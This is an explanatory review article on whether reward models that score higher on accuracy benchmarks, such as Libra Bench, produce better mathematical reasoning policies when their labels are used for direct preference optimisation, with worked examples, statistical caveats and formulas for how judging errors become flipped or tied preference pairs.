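# Does a more accurate reward model train a better reasoning policy under direct preference optimisation?

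## Reward models, preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

A large language model first learns to predict text and is then trained further to improve its responses. For mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, much of the data for this later stage can come from the model itself. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts each problem several times, the attempts are graded, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. A short program can grade the attempts by comparing final answers with a trusted key, which produces *gold labels*. Where no key exists, another model, the *reward model*, has to judge the attempts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way to train the policy on these judgements. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

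Benchmarks measure how often reward models make mistakes, but experiments have not consistently shown that the reward model with the fewest mistakes trains the policy that reasons best.

The sure way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and test the policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard but "prohibitively expensive", so developers mostly choose by benchmark accuracy. If accuracy says little about how well the trained policy will perform, they are choosing by the wrong measure. Answer keys cover only a small part of the problems a model could practise on, and a reward model good enough to replace them would make the rest usable. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed every problem that asked for a proof before training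 on a large mathematics collection, because matching final answers cannot check a proof. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) also report that the need for carefully annotated answers keeps most data out of reach.

### One problem, four solutions

*Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Li and Lu, 2024) includes an example from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. He writes six pages each time, which makes 12 pages a week and 624 in 52 weeks.

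Suppose the policy samples four solutions, which differ because sampling each word involves chance. Solutions A and B reach 624. Solution C forgets the second friend and gets 312. Solution D multiplies the 12 weekly pages by 12 months and gets 144. The reward model receives the problem with each solution. It isn't given the correct answer, 624, so it must redo the arithmetic or spot the mistake. Suppose it accurately judges A and B correct and C and D incorrect.

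Matching correct with incorrect solutions one to one gives two preference pairs, A over C and B over D. (Zhou and colleagues also sample four solutions per problem and match them one to one.) If the verdicts had split three to one, there would be one pair and two unused solutions. If all four verdicts had agreed, there would be no pair and the problem would drop out of training. This happens often. Lanchantin and colleagues, who drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random for each problem, had to skip roughly half of their mathematics prompts in each batch.

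When a reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, the usual method is to pair high-scoring attempts with low-scoring ones. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for agents that carry out long research tasks. For each task, it pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring, and keeps the pairs in which the chosen attempt has a strictly higher score. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

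DPO then trains the policy on the pairs from all the problems together. Ideally, whatever made A better than C, such as counting both friends, also becomes more likely on problems outside the training data.

### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined one that, for a single pair, comes to

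$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over all pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for losing). The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

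Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. Their difference is the margin. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margin. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at one half, falls as the policy comes to rank the pair the way the label does, and rises if the policy ranks it the other way.

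The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model constrains the policy. Suppose the log-probability of solution A has risen by 5 since the start of training and that of C has fallen by 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the margin is 1, the loss has dropped to 0.31 and the weight on the pair has dropped to 0.27. With $\beta=0.01$, the same change gives a margin of only 0.1, a loss of 0.64 and a weight of 0.48, which is only slightly below its starting value. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the weights on the pairs approach zero.

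The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model $r$ to human comparisons and then trains the policy to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

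$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation to evaluate. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assumed the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the subtraction. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives the expression inside the loss, and minimising the loss makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

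The formula does not include the reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model gives 0.98 to solution A and 0.03 to solution C, but gives 0.51 and 0.49 to two solutions to another problem. Both pairs enter the loss as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the loss treats them alike. *OffSeeker* uses its scores to pick the attempts and then discards the scores. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to discarding this detail and train on the reward scores instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated comparisons reflect the size of a difference, because two nearly equal responses each win some of the time. This information is missing when a reward model labels each pair only once.

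So a reward model contributes to DPO only by selecting the pairs and ordering the two solutions in each. Its scores can be badly off without doing harm if the selection and order stay the same. But a tiny error that reverses the order has the same effect as a large one, and training then pushes the policy towards the worse solution.

### Scores, verdicts and two measures of accuracy

The reward model in classic RLHF is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of text. It usually learns from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and no particular score marks the boundary between correct and incorrect answers. Using such a model to classify answers as correct or incorrect requires a threshold,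 and Zhou and colleagues searched for the one that gave the highest accuracy.

Other reward models write their verdict as text, and one that writes out its reasoning first is a *thinking judge*. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this reasoning in a small Llama model with no special training as a judge. When the model chose between two chat responses immediately, it agreed with the reference preference 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When it reasoned first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 samples, agreement rose to 68%. A number-output model trained on comparisons from the same dataset still did better, at 73 to 74%. Reasoning also takes more computing time, since the judge must write a long text while a number-output model needs one pass per response (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model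 Reasoning with Reward Models*).

A reward model's accuracy can mean two things. *Pointwise accuracy* is the share of single responses that it correctly classifies as right or wrong. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher. A model can have perfect pairwise accuracy without perfect pointwise accuracy. For example, a model might score a correct solution 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.6 on an easy problem, and a correct solution 0.4 and an incorrect one 0.1 on a hard problem. It scores the correct solution higher within each problem, but any single threshold classifies at most three of the four solutions correctly.

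The measure that matters for DPO depends on how the pairs are built. If the reward model's verdicts sort solutions into correct and incorrect, as in the example of James's letters, its pointwise errors go straight into the data. If the highest-scoring solution is paired with the lowest-scoring one, only the ranking within a problem matters. Most established benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, largely on general questions. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that neither pointwise nor pairwise accuracy reliably predicts how useful a reward model will be. Their evidence comes mainly from reinforcement learning and from picking the best of several finished answers, so it is only suggestive for DPO.

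### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

In *offline DPO* the pairs are fixed before training starts, though the responses in them may still come from the policy itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes sampling a batch from the policy in advance, which avoids the expense of repeatedly calling a judge during training. In *online DPO* the current policy keeps generating new responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a recent version in which the policy answers a batch of prompts at each iteration and another language model labels the resulting pairs.

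Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online DPO, using an answer key to supply the labels. The runs differed only in how often they updated the model that generated the pairs. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, solved 47.4% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. Replacing the sampling model with the current policy every 100 updates raised it to 58.9%, and full online training did about as well. If a reward model replaces the answer key, its errors enter offline training only once, on solutions from the starting policy, whereas in online training it has to judge solutions that its own earlier errors have helped to shape.

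### From human preferences to a model's own solutions

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023. They first tested it on film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, which have little to do with reasoning, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) extended DPO to mathematics. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, used the gold labels to sort the solutions into correct and incorrect, and formed ten pairs per problem. After four rounds, accuracy on the test problems had risen from 55.6% to 81.6%. In the first round, plain DPO reached 61.8%, compared with 73.1% for their version, which adds a term rewarding a high probability for the chosen solution. They attributed the gap to the DPO loss, which depends only on the margin between the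 chosen and rejected solutions. Training can therefore widen the margin while the probability of the chosen solution falls, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started from similar gold-labelled pairs but tried to locate the error in each rejected solution. The policy sampled four continuations from each step, and the earliest step from which none reached the right answer replaced the whole solution as the rejected response. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 74.8% with ordinary pairs to 78.5%. Wang and colleagues showed that much smaller models also benefit from DPO. When they alternated DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, a model of about 770 million parameters reached 37.4% on GSM8K, against 35.6% without the DPO step.

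Models surpassed these scores long ago, but the method is still used. All three groups had an answer key for every training problem, so their labels were nearly always right about the final answer. Pang and colleagues said that a more general reward model could replace the key, but warned that language models were known to be poor at verifying reasoning. In July 2025, Zhou and colleagues tried this with seven reward models that varied widely in accuracy.

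## The direct test: seven reward models labelling data for two policies

Zhou and colleagues had seven reward models label solutions written by two policies, without an answer key, and then trained both policies by DPO on each set of labels. They report that the more accurate reward models produced policies that reasoned better. The results are reasonable evidence that thinking judges train better policies than the other reward models available in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that a few extra points of accuracy are worth having.

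### Measuring the reward models

Zhou and colleagues built a test called Libra Bench to measure each reward model's accuracy. It contains 3,740 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The problems come from the hardest level of MATH-500, the 500-problem set that Lanchantin and colleagues also used, and from the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The reward model is given a problem and one solution and must judge whether the final answer is right, so the benchmark measures pointwise accuracy.

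The gold labels in the benchmark are close to perfect. Every AIME answer is a whole number, which a program can compare with the key. MATH-500 answers can take several equivalent forms, and a program may fail to match "1 + √19 and 1 − √19" with "1 ± √19", so three language models compared each final answer with the key. They disagreed in about 0.15% of cases, and people settled those.

One of the problems describes a list of positive integers that adds up to 30. Its most frequent number is 9, and its median is a whole number that doesn't appear in the list. The model that wrote the solution tried several lists and settled on one with a median of 4.5. It noted that this broke the condition but still answered 208, when the correct answer is 236. A careful judge can reject this solution without solving the problem, but has to work out the answer when a wrong solution has no visible flaw.

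| Type of reward model | Accuracy on Libra Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Number-output models | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B 55.1, ArmoRM-8B 59.3, InternLM2-20B-Reward 63.1, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B 65.7, AceMath-72B-RM 66.6 |
| Judges without long reasoning | Llama-3.1-70B 50.9, Skywork-Critic-70B 57.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.7, GPT-4o 65.8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.1, GPT-4.1 69.1 |
| Thinking judges | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 73.7, QwQ-32B 77.5, Qwen3-32B 78.1, DeepSeek-R1 78.8 |
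| Zhou and colleagues' own thinking judges | Libra-RM-32B 80.0, Libra-RM-32B-MATH 81.7 |

The thinking judges are clearly ahead, with the worst of them scoring almost five points higher than the best judge without long reasoning. Both groups did some reasoning, because the main prompt told every judge to work out its own answer before comparing. But Zhou and colleagues let the thinking judges write up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) and limited the others to 4,096.

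High scores on earlier benchmarks did not predict these results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3% on RewardBench, an older test of pairwise accuracy, the highest of any model in the comparison, but it was only five points better than guessing on Libra Bench.

### Training the most accurate judge

The best performer, Libra-RM-32B-MATH (Libra-MATH), started as Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 39,000 written judgements of solutions and about 187,000 examples of ordinary problem solving. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where about half of the tasks were ordinary problems to solve. In the other tasks, the model reasoned about a solution and scored it from 0 to 4. A threshold turned the score into a verdict, and the model earned a reward when the verdict matched the gold label. The model lost some reward for writing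 more than 16,384 tokens.

The fine-tuning stage mattered a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues skipped it and began with reinforcement learning, the judge reached only 68.9%, about the same as GPT-4.1. Training on solved problems as well as judgements helped a little, raising accuracy from 76.2% to 77.1% in a separate comparison after fine-tuning alone.

### The DPO runs

The two policies were R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, small models that DeepSeek had trained on text from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues took problems from Skywork-OR1, a public collection of training problems, and had each policy write four solutions to every problem. The seven reward models ranged in accuracy from about 55% to 82% and included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, Skywork-Critic, AceMath-72B-RM, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Libra-MATH.

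Each reward model labelled the solutions as correct or incorrect, and each correct solution was then paired with one incorrect solution to form a preference pair. Training ran for three epochs with a batch size of 256 and β = 0.01. With β this small, a wrongly labelled pair can keep pushing the policy in the wrong direction through all three epochs.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained policies on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 32 attempts at each problem, and reported pass@1, the average share of single attempts that were correct. They give exact figures for the policies that learned from Libra-MATH's labels:

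| Policy | Test | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 2.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 4.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 4.7 |

The results for the other six reward models appear only as points on a chart. Zhou and colleagues describe the relation between benchmark accuracy and pass@1 as consistent for both policies. They write that the number-output models and the judges without long reasoning improved the policies only slightly, that the thinking judges improved them more, and that Libra-MATH improved them most. Small models have since scored much higher. In the *First-step Evaluation Report*, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, solved 85.7% of the AIME 2025 problems.

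### How much 30 problems can show

An AIME year has 30 problems, so each score is an average over 960 attempts. Random variation in sampling gives each score a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.25/960}$, or 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 2.3 points. These are upper limits because they assume every attempt has a 50% chance of success, which maximises the variance. If a policy solved half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the standard error of its score would be about 1 point.

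The Qwen policy's gain on AIME 2024 could easily be luck, given the 2.3-point limit. The other two gains are about twice the limit. The three gains average 3.7 points with a standard error of at most 1.3, so training on Libra-MATH's labels very probably helped. The Llama result is cleaner because Zhou and colleagues measured that policy's starting score themselves. They took the Qwen policy's starting scores from two earlier publications, which may have used slightly different test settings.

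To test whether accuracy matters, we have to compare policies trained by different reward models with one another, not just with the starting policy. Their scores have little room to differ. Suppose the weakest reward model left the Qwen policy at 39.2% on AIME 2025, the strongest took it to 43.3%, and the other five fell evenly in between. Policies trained by neighbouring reward models would then score about 0.7 points apart. Separating two of these scores by twice the standard error could take more than a thousand attempts per problem, and Zhou and colleagues made 32. The differences would be easier to detect if the weakest reward models had made the policy worse than before training.

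More attempts would not add to the 30 problems. If one problem goes from never solved to always solved, the score rises by 3.3 points, so the gain might be quite different on another set of 30 problems.

In the later paper *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) are more cautious with tests of this size. They tested one unchanged policy twice on MATH-500, with 2,000 attempts each time, and it scored 74.85% and 73.90%. They treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless a statistical interval excludes zero. On the 30-problem AIME sets, where they made many comparisons, they draw no conclusions from any single significant result.

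Zhou and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. They also report no repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much two policies trained on the same labels with different random seeds would differ.

A correlation coefficient might not have helped much anyway. The reward models fall into two groups, the thinking judges with accuracy of about 74% or above and the rest at about 69% or below. If the first group trains better policies than the second, a line through all seven points will slope upwards even if accuracy makes no difference within either group. Libra-MATH, the most accurate reward model, did train the best policy, which is some evidence that accuracy matters within a group, but this would happen one time in seven if the policies' ranking were random.

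### Two missing comparisons

Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy on gold labels, so their results don't show how much labelling errors held the policies back. They could easily have done so, since the Skywork-OR1 problems come with reference answers, which they withheld to imitate unlabelled data. If gold labels had raised the Llama policy to 36% on AIME 2025, the 35.4% it reached with Libra-MATH's labels would have been close to the most DPO could get from these solutions, and a better judge would have helped little. A score of 45% with gold labels would have meant that Libra-MATH's errors lowered the policy's score by almost ten points.

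The experiment also did not include training on random labels, so some of the gain might come from the training procedure regardless of the labels. In reinforcement learning, for example, random rewards have improved some Qwen models. The differences between the seven reward models partly address this concern, since the procedure was the same for all seven. But without a random-label baseline, it's hard to tell whether the weakest reward models helped a little or were no better than chance.

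Agnihotri and Kapoor ran both comparisons with a different training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at a problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 72.2% of MATH-500 before training. It reached 72.8% with random rewards, 76.8% with a judge that never saw the answers, and 76.9% with the answer key. So the judge was about as useful as the key, and hardly any of the gain came from the training itself rather than the information in the rewards. Neither conclusion can be drawn from Zhou and colleagues' results.

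### What else differed between the reward models

Accuracy wasn't the only thing that changed from one reward model to the next.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Libra-MATH probably supplied different numbers of training pairs. Suppose two of the policy's four solutions are correct. A judge that gets all four verdicts right produces two pairs, one that also accepts a wrong solution produces one, and one that accepts all four produces none. On Libra Bench, where half the solutions were correct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepted 67% and Libra-MATH accepted 57%. With three passes over the pairs, more pairs also mean more updates to the policy. Zhou and colleagues do not report the number of pairs or equalise it, so part of Libra-MATH's advantage could come from having more data. If so, a developer with a weaker judge could make up some of the difference by sampling more problems.

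Zhou and colleagues tried more than one prompt for each judge and kept whichever gave the best accuracy on Libra Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.9% with one prompt and 67.1% with another, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 59.8% and 73.7%. They also chose the thresholds for the existing reward models to maximise benchmark accuracy. Overfitting to the benchmark is probably a small concern, since each threshold is a single number fitted to 3,740 solutions. The bigger concern is that they used the same prompts and thresholds on different problems, where the share of correct solutions may be far from half.

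Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on solutions to problems of mixed difficulty and then used it on problems that the policy mostly failed. On average, it gave the policy's solutions a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. With a cut-off of 50%, it would also have accepted only 65% of the correct solutions. The accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' labels on the Skywork-OR1 problems could likewise be well below the benchmark figures, and by different amounts for different reward models. Zhou and colleagues had the reference answers needed to measure that accuracy.

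Thresholds particularly disadvantage reward models that output a number. Pairing the highest-scoring solution with the lowest-scoring one would have avoided this problem. That might have helped AceMath-72B-RM, but it would have done little for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. On a separate set of mathematics pairs, where only the ranking counts, that model chose the better solution 63% of the time, compared with 93% for Libra-MATH.

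Both policies were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, as was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Libra-MATH's fine-tuning data also included public collections of DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The Skywork and AceMath reward models date from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 came out, and were probably trained on few solutions in its long, self-correcting style. One of the two policies also generated some of the solutions in Libra Bench, so training on this style could have raised both a judge's benchmark score and the quality of its labels. The same judge might do worse on both with a policy from another family.

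*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some support for the idea that a reward model's ancestry matters in addition to its benchmark accuracy. It identifies being on-policy, which roughly means that the reward model shares its origins with the policy, as a separate factor. Eight strong on-policy reward models had accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the policies they trained by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model trained the best policy. This was general training rather than mathematics, so the result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, but it shows that reward model accuracy can vary widely with almost no effect on the policy's score.

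Models that judge mathematics accurately are usually also good at solving it. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the two abilities across eight open models. In DPO the policy isn't trained on the judge's own reasoning, so the judge's skill at solving problems can affect the policy only through which responses are paired and which one is preferred. This skill therefore casts more doubt on the claim that developers need a benchmark like Libra Bench than on the claim that better labels help, because an ordinary mathematics exam for the judges might have predicted the results just as well.

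AIME 2024 and 2025 problems appear both in Libra Bench and in the final test of the policies. This needn't mean that answers leaked, because the policies didn't train on the benchmark, and a judge that had memorised AIME answers couldn't pass them on through its labels for other problems. But the overlap makes this an easy test of Libra Bench, which only had to predict results on problems it already contained. It is unclear whether Libra Bench would also predict a policy's progress in physics or programming.

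Some of these factors probably helped the thinking judges, and others may have hurt them. A cleaner experiment would take the labels of a single accurate judge, reverse a growing share of them at random, and keep the problems, solutions and number of pairs fixed.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same policies and more runs. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the most similar later experiment, using five thinking judges to label data for DPO. Their policy was a Llama-3-8B model that they had already fine-tuned on chat and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini wrote five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, 40,000 of them mathematical. Each judge compared all ten pairs of responses to a prompt. The response with the most wins became the chosen one, and the one with the fewest became the rejected one. Before DPO, the policy averaged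 45.0% on four mathematics tests.

| Judge | Average accuracy on five reward benchmarks (%) | Policy's mathematics average after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (Instruct) | 70.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7 | 45.9 |
| FARE-8B | 75.9 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM (their own) | 79.4 | 46.4 |

The order is almost what Zhou and colleagues would predict, and the correlation is about 0.84. But a 14-point difference in accuracy corresponds to only a 0.8-point difference in the policy, and four of the five policies are within 0.3 points of each other, too close to distinguish with one run per judge.

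The design may explain why the effect is so small. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, so the pairs did not contain the policy's own typical mistakes. It also probably solved most of the mathematics prompts, which are rewritten versions of fairly standard problems. If all five of its solutions to a prompt were correct, the judge's accuracy could make little difference. The judges also compared responses side by side, so they made ranking errors rather than classification errors. Accuracy could still have a strong effect in Zhou and colleagues' setting, but this experiment adds little evidence that it does.

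Experiments with reinforcement learning give mixed results. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) compares several ways of checking answers, using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and testing it on the same two AIME tests with 32 attempts per problem. It reports "a direct correlation" between the checker's ability and the trained policy's reasoning. However, checking an answer against a reference is easier than the task Zhou and colleagues set, and most of the mistakes are about whether two expressions are equivalent.

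Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, so the judges differed little in size, knowledge or ancestry. One was better at telling the policy's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. When only one of eight solutions was correct, it ranked that solution first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. The policy trained with the better judge scored 76.8% on MATH-500, against 75.5% for the other policy, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, so the better judge may not have improved the policy. They point out that in 57% of cases all eight attempts at a problem were correct or all eight were wrong, so there were no correct solutions to rank above incorrect ones, a limitation that also applies to DPO.

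Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found a looser link in the largest comparison of this kind, which used tasks without a single right answer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, they screened 52 judges, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with GRPO. The judges marked each response against a list of criteria. The researchers measured a judge's quality by its agreement with three expensive frontier models, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false positives and false negatives. Higher agreement often went with better policies, and very weak judges could seriously harm a policy. But agreement was not a reliable way to pick the best judge. On one set of medical questions, a policy trained with GPT oss 20B as the judge scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with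 the frontier models.

Two other judges in the same study, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, had almost identical agreement on the harder medical questions, with an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma trained one of the best policies, but Qwen trained policies that were worse than before training. In some of the runs, Qwen was judging a policy built from the same model as itself.

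## How errors in judging single answers become errors in pairs

Zhou and colleagues ranked their reward models by their accuracy in judging single solutions. But DPO trains on pairs, and each pair requires the reward model to judge one solution correct and another incorrect. If half of the policy's solutions are correct, Libra-MATH, which has an accuracy of 81.7%, gets both judgements right in only about 68% of pairs. On hard problems, this share can fall below 30%.

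### The make-up of a pair

Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are correct. The judge accepts a share $t$ of the correct solutions, its true-positive rate, and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, its false-positive rate. Correct solutions that the judge accepts then make up $pt$ of everything the policy wrote, and incorrect solutions that it accepts make up $(1-p)f$. The chance that an accepted solution really is correct is

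$$a=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

and the chance that a rejected solution really is incorrect is

$$b=\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-t)}$$

The quantity $a$ is the judge's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model keeps producing solutions until a judge accepts one, the judge's precision minus the model's original accuracy, $a-p$, predicted the improvement well, whereas the judge's accuracy alone did not. Someone who wants one good answer can ignore $b$, because the rejected solutions are discarded. DPO also trains on the rejected solutions, so it needs both $a$ and $b$ to be high.

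If each verdict depends only on whether that solution is correct, the errors are independent and the two chances multiply:

- The pair is in the right order with probability $ab$.
- It is flipped with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$.
- It is tied, with two correct solutions, with probability $a(1-b)$.
- It is tied, with two incorrect solutions, with probability $(1-a)b$.

Zhou and colleagues published the numbers of true and false verdicts for eight of their judges, but not the make-up of the resulting pairs. The pair shares in the next table come from putting these counts into these formulas with $p=0.5$, the share of correct solutions in Libra Bench.

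| Judge | Accuracy (%) | $t$ (%) | $f$ (%) | Right order (%) | Flipped (%) | Both incorrect (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra-MATH | 81.7 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 19.3 | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.7 | 90.3 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 4.7 | 27.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 30.1 | 47.9 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 21.6 |

Most of the bad pairs are ties, which make up 29.4% of all pairs for Libra-MATH, 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 42.6% for GPT-4.1. Flipped pairs are much rarer because a flip requires both a false positive and a false negative. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B accepts many more incorrect solutions than GPT-4.1 but produces half as many flips, because it rarely rejects a correct solution.

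Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce quite different data. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and each judge classifies 70% of solutions correctly. One judge accepts incorrect solutions as often as it rejects correct ones, which puts 49% of pairs in the right order and flips 9%. The other accepts every correct solution and 60% of the incorrect ones. This puts 62.5% of pairs in the right order and flips none, and the remaining 37.5% contain two incorrect solutions.

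### Hard problems and easy problems

Few training problems have as even a split of correct and incorrect solutions as Libra Bench. Suppose the policy solves a problem one time in ten and writes 1,000 solutions to it. At its benchmark rates, Libra-MATH would accept 89 of the 100 correct solutions and 228 of the 900 incorrect ones. Although it would reject three-quarters of the incorrect solutions, 72% of those it accepted would be incorrect, because the policy writes so many incorrect ones. Only 27.6% of the pairs would rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, and 70.8% would contain two incorrect solutions. False negatives would hardly affect the labels, since 98% of the rejected solutions would be incorrect.

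On an easy problem, which the policy solves nine times in ten, false negatives do the damage. About 56% of Libra-MATH's pairs would then contain two correct solutions. The same calculation for all three judges gives these shares of pairs in the right order:

| Judge | Hard problem, $p=0.1$ (%) | Balanced problem, $p=0.5$ (%) | Easy problem, $p=0.9$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra-MATH | 27.6 | 67.8 | 41.4 |
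| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 18.7 | 58.0 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.2 | 47.9 | 18.9 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B leads GPT-4.1 by ten points on the balanced problem but has no lead on the hard one. Accuracy on a balanced benchmark gives equal weight to $t$ and $1-f$, so it cannot be used to tell which of these two judges would label hard problems better.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports a more extreme case. Most judges lean towards accepting, but the small reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions in one test and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set would be 79.4%, slightly below Libra-MATH's. On the hard problem, however, 74% of AceMath-7B-RM's pairs would be in the right order, according to the formula. The comparison probably favours AceMath-7B-RM, because the incorrect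 solutions in that test were artificially corrupted and may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. But it suggests that a strict judge can be much better for hard problems than a slightly more accurate lenient one.

Difficulty mainly changes the number of ties. Among pairs that do contain one correct and one incorrect solution, the ratio of rightly ordered pairs to flipped ones is

$$\frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b)}=\frac{t\,(1-f)}{f\,(1-t)}$$

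and $p$ has cancelled out. This ratio is about 24 to 1 for Libra-MATH, 12 to 1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 5 to 1 for GPT-4.1. If ties are left out, the flip rates are therefore about 4%, 7% and 17% on hard and easy problems alike, as long as $t$ and $f$ stay the same.

These error rates probably change with difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as judges of one another's solutions. The judges recognised correct solutions less often as problems got harder. Their ability to catch incorrect solutions showed no clear trend, except that two thinking judges got worse at it on harder problems. In Gupta and Joshi's study, a judge without access to the answers rejected 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. If Libra-MATH rejected 49% of correct solutions on the hard problem above, only 17%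 of its pairs would be in the right order, and the flipped share would rise from 1.2% to about 5.5%.

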